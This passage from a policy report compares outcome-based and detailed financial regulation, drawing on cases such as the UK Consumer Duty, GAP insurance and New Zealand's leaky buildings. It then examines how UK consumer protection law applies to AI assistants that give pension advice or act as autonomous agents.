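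### Finding out whether the standard has worked

Outcome standards have many supporters, but Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the usual reasons for favouring them as largely theoretical and says that researchers have produced little empirical work on their strengths and weaknesses. He calls outcome standards "performance-based regulation". In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), he had already cited Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason for caution.

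Coglianese leaves open the use of such rules, but he wants regulators to compare how each option would work in practice, including how they would enforce it and what side effects it might have. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead argued earlier, in *Performance-Based Regulation*, that success depends on whether an agency can specify, measure and monitor performance. If it cannot, a company may break the standard unnoticed.

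To enforce an outcome standard, a regulator needs evidence of what happened to customers. A bank whose assistant recommends the bank's own loans can see a customer's income, the loan she takes and whether she later misses payments, and the FCA can ask the bank for these records. The deployer of a general-purpose assistant often has no such records, so the regulator would find the same standard much harder to enforce.

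Outcomes are still hard to measure under detailed rules. A regulator can enforce a rule that assistants must show a link to free debt advice without knowing what happened to users, but it can't tell whether the link helped unless it finds out. A useless rule can therefore stay in force for years, even when compliance is excellent.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand provides the most expensive example of an outcome-based regime that lacked these conditions. On 1 January 1993, a performance-based building code replaced the country's prescriptive rules. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to improve the economy's performance by encouraging innovation and efficiency in construction. The code required the finished building to keep out moisture adequately, but did not specify how to build the walls. Builders could use a method that the regulator had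 already approved, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would work.

Many new houses had a Mediterranean look, with narrow eaves or none and a continuous plaster-like cladding. Water that got behind the cladding could not easily drain or dry out, and it rotted the timber frame. Builders were also increasingly using untreated timber, which decays faster. Some owners discovered the damage only years later. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability. Other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion, or 18% of the country's annual output.

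The political scientist Peter May, who has studied the case in detail, sees it mainly as a failure of accountability. The code gave builders more discretion, but the government did not ensure that competent people checked how they used it, or that those responsible would be held accountable for mistakes. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) also finds gaps in accountability where regulators of fire safety, food safety and nuclear plants moved from prescribing actions to overseeing systems or results. He warns that these gaps can allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

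Local authorities also applied the code separately, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weak feedback from their experience to the national system. The government could not rely on insurance and lawsuits to discipline builders either. An insurer can price a risk when it has records of similar buildings, but nobody had long experience of the new combinations of design and material. By the time claims arrived, many of the companies that had built the houses no longer existed.

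AI assistants could fail in a similar way. Bad pension advice may cause harm 20 years later, when the deployer has closed and the model is no longer in use. The developer, the system provider and the deployer can blame one another, as builders, cladding manufacturers and certifiers did. Insurers have little history to help them price the risk. Assistants have some advantages over houses, because companies can record what an assistant tells people and correct a fault for all users at once. But a faulty update also reaches all users at once, and a correction does not restore money they have already lost.

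The case is a less clear argument for detailed rules. The regulator's approved methods had come to accept untreated timber, so a builder who followed them could still contribute to the problem. New Zealand also did not return to a fully prescriptive code. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the reforms, reports that the regime that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based, though more conservative. The new regime gave builders less room to experiment at the owners' expense.

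### Detailed regimes can arrive late

Disappointment with one kind of regulation tends to make another look better than it is. In *Best Practice Regulation*, Mumford describes how officials repeatedly adopt an approach with optimism, find that it falls short, and turn to a new ideal. The European Union's AI Act, which is more prescriptive than the UK's regime, has already fallen short in one respect because its main duties are behind schedule.

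The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Companies that provide these systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties are management-based rules, but companies were to rely on technical standards for the details of compliance, and the European standards bodies did not finish the standards in time. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

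When the original deadline arrived, the EU was still working out the details that, in Kaplow's terms, rules must settle in advance. Meanwhile, the Consumer Duty already applied to any UK bank that gave its customers a chatbot. Pressure to reduce the burden on business also contributed to the EU's delay, and the delay does not prove that the EU's duties will work badly once they apply. Outcome standards also require some specification. The Treasury Committee was still asking for guidance on AI two and a half years after the Duty took effect. But a regulator can enforce a broad duty, at least in flagrant cases, before it has finished the guidance, whereas detailed rules do not protect consumers until they are finished.

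TheCityUK goes further and warns that parts of the EU's framework may be rigid and quickly outdated. As an industry body, it has an interest in lighter rules, but one of its arguments is persuasive. If regulated assistants have to interrupt users with warnings and mandatory screens, people may move to unregulated ones that don't, and lose the other protections that regulation provides. TheCityUK also recommends Singapore's practice of regularly updating its guidance, which would reduce the cost of rewriting. In the invented example, if each of the four later versions of the rule cost £1 million instead of £10 million, the rule would cost £19 million for 50,000 cases, well below the £51 million for the outcome standard.

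A legislature can use detailed rules for some duties and outcome standards for others. Black recommends tiers, with detailed rules in some areas beneath broad principles that cover whatever the rules miss. A detailed rule could require an agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it borrows money in her name, since the same question arises every time and a supervisor can test for it. An outcome standard works better for whether the loan suits her, at least where the company can see her finances. Where it cannot, the regulator may have to fall back on a management-based rule, such as a duty to test the assistant on realistic cases of people in debt.

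## Have outcome-based regimes improved results for consumers?

Outcome-based regimes have improved results for some consumers, mostly where a regulator singled out a product and pressed firms to change it. There is much less evidence that such rules raise standards across a whole market. A new duty usually applies to an entire industry from one date, which leaves no similar customers outside it for comparison. Interest rates, car prices and inflation also affect what customers get and can make a regime look better or worse than it is.

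Firms respond to these rules by producing many policies, assessments and board reports. These documents are evidence of effort, but customers benefit only if the firm then changes a price, a product or how it treats them.

### Treating Customers Fairly and payment protection insurance

Treating Customers Fairly, a programme the FSA ran in the 2000s, was a predecessor of the Consumer Duty. In July 2006 the FSA defined fair treatment through six outcomes for consumers. One was that any advice customers received should be suitable and take account of their circumstances. Firms had until the end of 2008 to show that they were consistently treating customers fairly.

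Throughout those years, banks and other lenders were selling payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Many buyers did not need it, could never have claimed on it, or did not know they had it. The charity Citizens Advice formally complained about the market in 2005. The FSA fined several sellers, including Alliance & Leicester, which paid £7 million in 2008. In 2009 the FSA asked firms to stop selling one of the worst types of policy, in which the lender added the whole premium to a personal loan at the start. Most of the compensation came after 2011, when the banks lost a court challenge over how they had to handle PPI complaints. Firms eventually paid customers more than £38 billion.

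That sum overstates the programme's failure, because lenders had sold many of the policies before the programme existed, and the FSA began regulating PPI sales only in 2005. PPI sellers also had to follow detailed rules on selling insurance, and those didn't prevent the mis-selling either, so the episode is a poor test of outcome standards against detailed rules. It does show that firms can spend years documenting their fairness while continuing to sell a profitable product that is bad for many of its buyers.

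The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK public bodies, examined the regulation of mis-selling in 2016. Insurance Age's *NAO issues warning on FCA's value for money over mis-selling* reports that the NAO concluded fines and redress appeared to have substantially reduced firms' financial incentive to mis-sell, but that the FCA could not know whether its actions were reducing mis-selling overall. Reichman's *FCA criticised for failure to understand cost of compliance* reports that the FCA also did not know how much its actions cost firms. Without both figures, nobody could say whether the regime was worth its cost.

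### The pause in GAP insurance

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance is the best-documented case under the Consumer Duty. When a car is stolen or written off, ordinary motor insurance usually pays the car's market value at the time. GAP insurance pays the difference between that value and a higher figure, such as the original price or the outstanding loan.

According to the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints against the FCA, the FCA told GAP insurers in September 2023 that it was concerned about value. The average premium was £330, but only 1.5% of policyholders had claimed in 2022, and the average payout was £608. Insurers were paying out about 6% of premiums in claims, while the businesses selling the policies sometimes took more than 70% of the premium in commission.

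The FCA considered the insurers' replies inadequate. Six of them, which held about 80% of the market, agreed to pause sales by 8 February 2024, and seven smaller ones stopped in May. An insurer could restart sales only after showing that its product offered fair value.

Some in the industry disputed the figures, according to Motor Finance Online. They argued that data from the first year of cover would make GAP insurance look worse than it was, because a policy usually lasts several years and potential claims grow as the car loses value. However, the FCA's ratio compared premiums written in 2022 with claims settled in 2022, which would include claims on older policies. A rough calculation also suggests that policy length does not explain the low ratio. If 1.5% of customers claim each year and receive £608, the expected payout is about £9 a year, or £27 over three years, which is 8% of the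 £330 premium.

The industry had a stronger argument about timing. Used cars held their value unusually well after the pandemic, which kept GAP claims small.

The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* shows that the share of premiums paid out in claims on stand-alone policies rose sharply after the intervention.

| Year | Share of premiums paid out | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
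| 2022 | 7% | The Duty was not yet in force |
| 2023 | 22% | The Duty began in July, and the FCA wrote to insurers in September |
| 2024 | 104% | Insurers paused sales, and some restarted |
| 2025 | 53% | Sales continued after the relaunch |

The claims ratio for GAP insurance, which is used as a measure of value for customers, rose about sevenfold between 2022 and 2025, but the FCA warns against relying on these figures. The ratio divides the claims paid in a year by the premiums written in that year. Suppose an insurer normally sells £1 million of policies a year and pays £70,000 in claims, a ratio of 7%. If a pause in sales cuts its premiums to £70,000 while claims on old policies continue at the same level, the ratio rises to 100%, though no customer has got a better deal. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2024* attributes the 2024 figure to this effect. The 2025 figure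 may still be distorted, since many claims came from policies bought before the pause.

The ratio had also tripled in 2023, before any insurer paused sales. Falling used car prices may explain part of this, and insurers were already reporting significantly higher claims for 2024.

Lower commission is the clearest sign of a real improvement. The FCA named four insurers that could resume sales in May 2024 and said that those back on the market were paying materially lower commission. That leaves more of each premium for claims, whatever happens to car prices. But customers did not necessarily pay less. Motor Finance Online reports that some providers returned with large price rises and some brokers left the market.

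In July 2024 Mills, then an executive director at the FCA, said that the changes would save customers around £70 million. The FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024) explains how the regulator reached this figure. It assumed that the share of premiums paid out would rise from 6.26% to around 30%, and applied the difference to the £308.4 million of premiums written in 2022:

(30% − 6.26%) × £308.4 million = £73.2 million

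This projection assumes that sales return to their old level. If premiums fell by half, the same improvement would be worth about £37 million.

The intervention also interrupted sales of GAP insurance. The FCA estimated that nobody would be able to buy it for three to four weeks from 14 May 2024, and did not later check when sales had resumed. Some drivers may have missed their chance to buy cover, because insurers often sell it only within 90 days of a car's purchase. The Complaints Commissioner found the decision reasonable but was not sure that the FCA had fully considered these drivers.

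It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Duty. The FCA had raised concerns about the value of GAP insurance in 2019, and insurers also had to follow separate rules on product value. Linklaters' *Bridging the gap* concludes that the Duty gave the regulator leverage to act on a longstanding problem. Gadget insurance provides a rough comparison. The Duty covers it too, but the share of its premiums paid out in claims fell from 42% to 36% in 2025. This suggests that the pressure on GAP insurers mattered more than the Duty's existence, although the two products differ in many ways.

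### Savings rates

The Duty began soon after a sharp rise in interest rates. The Bank of England's base rate, which influences what banks pay savers, rose from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5% in July 2023. The FCA's *Cash Savings Market Review 2023* found that between January 2022 and May 2023, nine of the largest savings providers passed on only 28% of the increase to easy-access savers, compared with an average of 80% between 2004 and 2009.

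In 2020 the FCA consulted on a detailed rule, the "single easy access rate", which was meant to stop banks paying loyal savers less than new ones. In 2023 it decided not to revive the proposal, arguing that competition was improving rates and that the Duty gave it more flexibility to act against particular firms.

A year later, the FCA (2024) reported that the average easy-access rate had risen from 1.66% to 2.11%, and estimated that savers would receive an extra £4 billion a year. Multiplying the increase of 0.45 percentage points by the £909 billion in easy-access accounts gives roughly the same figure. If the FCA calculated it this way, the estimate counts the entire increase as a gain, including any part that would have happened without the Duty. Rates were already rising before the Duty, and banks had begun to pass on more of each increase in the base rate. The base rate also rose another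 quarter point just after the Duty took effect.

The Duty took effect a year later for closed accounts than for those still on sale, so the closed accounts provide a comparison group for its first year. In the FCA's analysis of the nine firms, the median rate rose by 0.5 percentage points on open accounts and by 0.4 points on closed ones. If the closed accounts show what would have happened without the Duty, the Duty added only about 0.1 points, or £10 a year for a saver with £10,000.

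This is a crude estimate from rounded figures. The true effect could be larger, because the FCA was also pressing banks to review their closed accounts early, or smaller, because banks have a commercial reason to raise rates on the accounts that attract new savers. In any case, the gap between open and closed accounts widened slightly, although the FCA had said in 2023 that it expected the gap to narrow.

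More recent figures are mixed. *Are savings rates keeping pace with Bank Rate?* (Yurday, 2026) uses Bank of England data on banks' advertised rates. When the base rate rose by 5 points between January 2022 and August 2023, the instant-access rate rose by 2.45 points, or 49% of the increase. When the base rate fell by 1.5 points between July 2024 and December 2025, the instant-access rate fell by 0.59 points, or 39% of the cut. Savers therefore lost less from the cut than one might have expected, which is consistent with the Duty having an effect, but a bank also has less room to cut a rate that is already close to 2%. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the instant-access rate fell further, from 2.20% to 2.08%, even though the base rate did not change.

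The banks' value assessments improved less clearly than their rates. When the FCA reviewed the nine firms' assessments of their lowest-paying accounts, it found that in many of them the firms were trying to validate earlier pricing decisions. Some firms compared their rates only with those of other low-paying banks. Some accounts required savers to renew a bonus every year to keep a higher rate, and most savers did not. At least one firm had not identified this as a concern.

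### The FCA's figures for the whole market

The FCA's *7. Putting consumers' needs first* compares consumer results over the regulator's three-year strategy. Its complaint figures count cases in which the Financial Ombudsman Service sided with the customer, and its other figures come from the FCA's Financial Lives survey.

| Measure | Baseline | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld complaints about unsuitable advice or mis-selling | 19,965 (2021) | 10,106 | 7,989 | 9,794 |
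| Upheld complaints about fees and charges | 2,785 (2021) | 2,241 | 1,249 | 1,128 |
| Upheld complaints about customer service and administration | 12,830 (2021) | 13,092 | 14,931 | 13,791 |
| Consumers offered a product they wanted at a price or on terms they felt were "completely unreasonable" | 7% (2020) | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Consumers with confidence in the financial services industry | 41% (2020) | 41% | 43% | 39% |

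The FCA says it has made good progress and points to the fall in complaints about mis-selling. But most of that fall came between 2021 and 2022, before the Duty took effect. In 2024, the Duty's first full calendar year, these complaints rose by 23%.

The FCA attributes some of the worse results partly to the economy. It suggests that inflation may have made more people feel that prices were unreasonable, and that economic fluctuations may have reduced confidence. Both explanations are plausible, but outside events could also explain some of the improvements, so the figures are weak evidence for or against the Duty. The FCA also accepts that firms have more to do on customer support.

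A year after the Duty began, the head of the review site Smart Money People said its review data showed that customers were not seeing the Duty's impact (MoneyAge, *Customers 'not seeing the impact' of Consumer Duty one year on*). Customers choose whether to write these reviews, so the reviews may not represent everyone.

An independent evaluation would help, but the government said in March 2024 that it had no plans to publish a report on the Duty's impact, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2024). The charity Fairbanking (2023) had already recommended that the FCA set clear, consistent indicators so that people could compare firms' results. MoneyAge's *NAO says regulators need to 'prove' they protect consumers* also reports that the NAO found that the FCA and the water, energy and communications regulators could not prove they were responding effectively to consumers'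 concerns.

### What firms know about their customers' outcomes

A firm could fill part of this gap through its own monitoring, since it can see which customers complain, cancel or fall into arrears. But in a review published in June 2024, the FCA found that some larger insurers focused on whether staff had completed a process rather than on what customers got from it. For example, an insurer might record that it answered 95% of claims letters within five days without checking whether it had paid the right claims. In the same period, the FCA found shortcomings in how insurers designed and reviewed their products, and warned that it could repeat the GAP intervention in other markets, according to Insurance Times' *'We'll continue to take action where we see poor value,' says director*.

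The problem remained three years after the Duty began. The FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring, summarised in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026), found that some firms had not clearly defined good and poor outcomes at important stages of a customer's dealings with them, or explained the thresholds they used. Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty* (2026) notes in its account of the review that collecting more data is not necessarily the answer.

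Another FCA review, on products and services, found that firms could not show whether their changes had improved customers' outcomes, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. This makes it harder to evaluate the Duty as a whole. If an insurer rewrites a policy document and complaints then fall, the new wording may have helped customers understand their cover, or there may have been fewer storms that year. The insurer could find out by sending the new document to half of its customers first and comparing the two groups.

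### Redress and enforcement

Compensation is a more tangible result than a better monitoring report. According to the FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*, its insurance work contributed to £200 million in compensation for 270,000 people whose insurers had underpaid them for written-off cars, or about £740 each. These customers clearly benefited, although the payments correct a harm the insurers should not have caused.

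The report also credits the Duty's fair value rules with saving people who pay for insurance monthly around £157 million a year. Paying monthly is a form of credit, and the base rate was falling for much of this period, so cheaper borrowing may account for part of the saving.

Formal enforcement has been slower. The FCA opened its first investigation under the Duty in August 2024, more than a year after the rules took effect. The number of open cases rose from one in March 2025 to 11 in March 2026. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), a newsletter published in July, describes these investigations and a range of supervisory interventions, but no completed penalty. One investigation concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by reducing its features. Another concerns a small financial adviser that may not have carried out or documented its fair value assessments, which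 could be a breach even if it did not overcharge its clients.

The FCA argues that it can often stop harm without an investigation. It has commissioned around 30 reviews by outside experts that refer to the Duty, and it has asked firms to accept restrictions on their business. For example, a fund manager that could not show it was delivering fair value agreed to stop taking new investors and to stop charging fees to its existing funds. The manager later went into liquidation. Such action can protect customers years before a case would end in a fine.

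Consumer advocates told a House of Lords committee that the FCA was not doing enough to enforce the Duty effectively, according to Insurance Post's *Peers told FCA is not up to standard*. In July 2026 the consumer group Which? told MPs that the FCA's interventions in insurance had been too narrow and shallow and had left widespread harm unaddressed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Which? on consumer finance oral evidence follow-up* (2026). Eleven open investigations could mean that serious breaches are rare or that the FCA finds few of them, so the number cannot settle this disagreement.

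### Australia's design and distribution obligations

Australia has taken more cases to judgment under a narrower set of duties. Since October 2021, a company that issues a financial product there has had to publish a "target market determination", which describes the customers the product is likely to suit. The company must also take reasonable steps to ensure the product reaches those customers, and review the determination if events suggest it is no longer appropriate. These obligations aim at an outcome but are mostly management-based rules. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can take a company to court or order it to stop selling a product.

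In July 2024 the Federal Court ordered American Express to pay A$8 million over two credit cards it offered with a department store. An unusually high number of applicants were cancelling, and some had thought they were applying for a loyalty card. The company should have recognised this as a sign that its target market determination might be wrong, but it continued to issue the cards. The law required the company to respond to this evidence, even though nobody had set a numerical limit for cancellations.

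Other cases were more directly about process. Bit Trade, which runs the Kraken cryptocurrency exchange in Australia, had to pay A$8 million in December 2024 for offering a form of borrowing to more than 1,100 customers without a target market determination. The court also found that the lender Firstmac had promoted an investment fund to 780 people with term deposits, which are much safer, without taking reasonable steps to ensure the fund reached its target market.

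ASIC won its first penalty within three years of the obligations taking effect. One likely reason is that it did not have to prove that any customer had lost money or that the product was poor value, which is harder than proving that a document is missing. For the same reason, these judgments provide little evidence about whether Australians now hold more suitable products. To find out, researchers would have to compare what people bought before and after October 2021, ideally using products that the law exempts, such as ordinary company shares, as a comparison group.

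### Outcomes-focused rules for solicitors

In October 2011 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) introduced a similar approach, "outcomes-focused regulation", for solicitors in England and Wales. Its new code of conduct set mandatory outcomes for clients and listed "indicative behaviours", examples of how solicitors might achieve them. In November 2019 the SRA replaced the code with shorter standards, partly because its handbook had become long and complicated. The new standards still relied on broad duties rather than detailed rules.

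Changes in clients' experiences during those eight years are difficult to attribute to the code. From 2012 the SRA also licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners, and in 2013 the government withdrew legal aid from many family and civil cases. Either change could have affected prices, complaints and the kinds of client who used solicitors. The code took effect for all solicitors on the same day, so there was no obvious comparison group.

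There is better evidence on the cost of legal work. The 2011 code required solicitors to give clients the best possible information about the likely overall cost of their case. But this applied only once somebody had become a client, and people also need to know prices when choosing a solicitor. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found that only 17% of legal services providers published their prices online. The SRA responded with a detailed rule that has required firms since December 2018 to publish price information for certain common services, including conveyancing and probate. The SRA can check compliance by looking at a firm's website.

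## Which AI assistants do consumer protection duties reach today?

The Consumer Duty applies only to firms that the FCA regulates, such as banks and insurers, so its record so far comes from them. Many popular AI assistants belong to companies outside that group. If two assistants give a user the same bad answer about a pension, the user may therefore be able to seek compensation free of charge from only one of the companies behind them.

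Suppose a 60-year-old man has £25,000 in an old workplace pension. He asks an assistant whether to move it into a personal pension that his bank sells, which charges 0.4% a year instead of 1%. The assistant recommends the move, which saves him £150 a year in charges. But it doesn't ask whether the old pension has a guaranteed annuity rate, a promise to turn the savings into a lifelong income on set terms. His pension guarantees 10%, or £2,500 a year, while the open market offers 7%, or £1,750. By moving, he gives up £750 a year for life. The law requires professional advice before giving up such a guarantee only if it is worth more than £30,000, so nobody else checks his decision.

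### The same answer from three assistants

If the assistant is the chatbot in his bank's app, the Consumer Duty applies. Guarantees are a well-known feature of older pensions, so a prudent bank would foresee that recommending a transfer without asking about them could cause harm. According to Albu, the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it.

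The chatbot may also have given advice that the bank has no permission to give. UK law separates guidance, such as explaining what an annuity is, from regulated advice, which involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances and requires a separate permission. Mills describes a newer option called targeted support, in which authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. Telling one man to move his pension looks like regulated advice.

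A specialist advice app needs that permission from the start, because recommending pensions is its business. Besides the Consumer Duty, its owner must follow suitability rules, which require an adviser to learn enough about a customer before recommending anything. The man can sue for a breach of the suitability rules, but not of the Duty.

If the owner launches the app without authorisation, it may commit a criminal offence, but its customers have less protection. The ombudsman and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which pays customers when a firm has failed, generally deal only with authorised firms. The man could still sue the company for his losses, but he could recover them only if it had the money.

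The third assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* explains that the FCA does not regulate these tools, because they respond to all sorts of prompts and are not set up to help with financial advice. The man could try to sue for negligence or breach of contract, but he would have to show that he was entitled to rely on the answer, and the terms of use probably told him to check it.

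| | Bank's chatbot | Authorised advice app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suitability rules | If the answer is regulated advice | Yes | No |
| General consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free complaint to the ombudsman | Yes | Yes | No |
| FSCS cover if the company fails | Usually, within limits | Usually, within limits | No |

### Where the perimeter runs

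Whether a company falls within the regulatory perimeter depends on what it does rather than what kind of company it is, so in principle even a dentist could be covered. As Mills explains, a company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity "by way of business" in relation to a specified product or investment. The Treasury defines the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Its owner runs it commercially, but pension questions may be a tiny part of what people ask, so it is debatable whether the owner gives pension advice by way of business. Mills wants the FCA to examine this question, how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, and how the rules on financial promotions apply.

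The FCA's explanations are inconsistent. Its note on young investors relies on what a tool is set up to do, which puts the general-purpose chatbot outside the perimeter. But according to Albu, the FCA's November statement on AI agents advised technology providers to assess what their agents actually do. By that measure, the chatbot and the advice app did the same thing for the man with the pension. The FCA's view does not bind the courts, which could read the law either way.

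If a pension provider paid the chatbot's owner a fee for every customer it sent, the recommendation would look much more like promoting or arranging an investment, and the chatbot's position would be harder to defend. Mills warns that referral fees, paid placement and similar arrangements could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt.

The boundary also affects competition. Regulated firms told the review that they could not offer the personalised help that unregulated AI platforms already give. If the bank's chatbot declined the pension question, the man could ask a general-purpose one. However, only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and Mills sees a possible benefit in tools that reach the rest. An imperfect answer may be better for them than none, so extending the perimeter to every chatbot could also do harm.

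Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose tools in personal finance within three to six months of July 2026. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. A middle course is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without making the company apply for full authorisation.

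### What users believe about their protection

Few users could be expected to know all this, and two surveys for the FCA suggest that many do not. In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers with an everyday bank account. It asked what they could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose tool for advice about investments. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* gives the results:

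| Answer | All 5,026 consumers | The 900 who had used AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly chose neither formal route | 40% | 39% |
| Wrongly chose one or both routes | 21% | 41% |
| Did not know | 39% | 20% |

The two routes were a complaint that the company would have to consider fairly and a complaint to the ombudsman. People who had used AI for their finances were about twice as likely to believe in a protection that did not exist. They were also more willing to give an answer, but that does not explain the whole difference. Excluding those who did not know, 66% of all consumers answered correctly, compared with 49% of those who had used AI for personal finance. The survey cannot show whether using AI creates the false belief or whether people who feel protected are more willing to use it.

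People who trusted AI tools were more likely to believe, mistakenly, that there was a route to complain. Among people who used AI at least monthly, 39% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them believed this, compared with 18% of those who did not. Yonder calls the correct answer "no formal recourse", which slightly overstates the point, since a user may still have a claim in court.

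In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It reported that 44% of the whole sample mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. That belief is partly right, because financial regulation does cover a bank's chatbot. The survey also found that 32% wrongly expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong, which is clearer evidence of a misunderstanding.

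Earlier interviews and discussions with consumers suggest why people are confused. According to the DRCF's *New report on consumer use and understanding of generative AI*, people tend to assume that regulation is in place when they use generative AI in a financial services setting, and they treat a well-known provider as a sign that they can trust a tool. Both assumptions work reasonably well inside a bank's app, but they mislead people who ask a well-known general-purpose chatbot about their pension.

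Some people are already asking such questions. Corporate Adviser reports that 29% of the survey respondents who had looked for pension advice in the previous year used AI. Only 5% of respondents had looked for such advice, so this is about 70 people. Most people who used AI when choosing common financial products also compared its answer with other sources, which offers some protection. But comparing charges would not have revealed the guarantee in the man's old pension.

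### Strain along the autonomy spectrum

All three assistants in the example recommend something and leave the decision to the man. The legal position changes as an assistant does more. On the autonomy spectrum, Mills names each level after the role that remains for the human:

- **Level 1, operator:** the man asks what an annuity is, and the assistant explains.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** they compare pension charges together, and he refines the search.
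- **Level 3, consultant:** the assistant recommends a transfer, and he decides.
- **Level 4, approver:** the assistant prepares the transfer, and he authorises it.
- **Level 5, observer:** the assistant moves his savings within limits he set in advance, and he monitors the results.

Mills then assesses how well five parts of the UK's financial rules would work at each level. In this simplified version of his table, "harder" stands for his phrase "increasing complexity".

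| Regime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | Harder | Pressure point |
| Senior managers' accountability | Works | Works | Works | Harder | Pressure point |
| Line between advice and guidance | Works | Works | Harder | Pressure point | Firms may exploit the gap |
| Perimeter | Works | Harder | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | May no longer match the market |
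| Operational resilience | Harder | Harder | Harder | Pressure point | Failures may spread across the system |

Operational resilience, in the last row, is a firm's ability to keep important services running. It is under strain even at level 1 because many firms may depend on the same few AI providers.

The difficulty for the Consumer Duty starts at level 4. If the man approves a ready-made transfer with one tap, the bank will struggle to show that he understood what he was giving up. At level 5, an agent might make thousands of small decisions over several years. Mills doubts that a single consent at the start would be enough, and points out that customers could lose money before they notice anything wrong.

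The perimeter runs into problems two levels before the Duty does. At level 3, where the pension answer falls, Mills expects the Duty to work well for the companies it covers, but he already sees activity that resembles regulated advice outside its reach. People already use AI in this way. Among the 769 people in the FCA survey who used it for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing a pension, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, while 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. For now, the limits on which companies the Duty covers affect more people than the problems it would face with autonomous agents.

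The ratings are Mills's judgement, based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, and those for the higher levels are forecasts. The favourable rating for the Duty at level 3 may be too generous, because some firms have not yet clearly defined good outcomes even for their existing services, and personalised recommendations add more outcomes to check.

### The FCA's guidance in 2026

The Treasury Committee had raised these problems before Mills reported. In January 2026, it called for FCA guidance by the end of the year and criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see how AI developed. By April, firms were asking the DRCF's regulators to tie outcome-based rules to different levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

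On 19 October the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. The examples are most useful to companies that already have to follow the Duty, like the man's bank. The FCA relied on persuasion for providers outside the perimeter. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA urged these providers to make clear the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance, and that it was folding six of the Mills Review's seven recommendations into existing work.

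On 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) set out how the DRCF's four regulators apply existing law to personal agents that act for consumers. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a joint letter about what it expects of companies bringing these agents to market. In the letter, it complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

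Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, and the FCA published its approach to agentic AI. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA was already talking to companies planning such products, and that it warned that some would need authorisation at launch and others later. Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the requirement. In July, by contrast, Mills had not seen technology firms trying to enter financial services as a core business.

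Stan places the legal line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging borrowing. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it leaves out financial advice and financial promotions, which Albu reports may also require authorisation. An assistant can do either without touching anyone's money, so the man's assistant could cross the line by recommending the transfer, before it fills in any forms.

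The statement also concerns customers' own agents. If the man's agent asks the bank to move his pension, the bank should be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the man has agreed to and what the agent may do. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by agents at all. A bank could therefore have duties about the results of a transaction started by somebody else's unregulated assistant.

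*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA issued further advice on 30 November, saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. By then the FCA had already published a good deal, ahead of the committee's deadline. But examples of good practice cannot extend the Duty to new companies, because Parliament decides how far it reaches.

### General consumer law in the UK

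General consumer law covers all three assistants. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices, such as misleading people, leaving out important information, or taking less care than one could reasonably expect of an honest business, where this is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires fair contract terms and, for paid services, reasonable care and skill.

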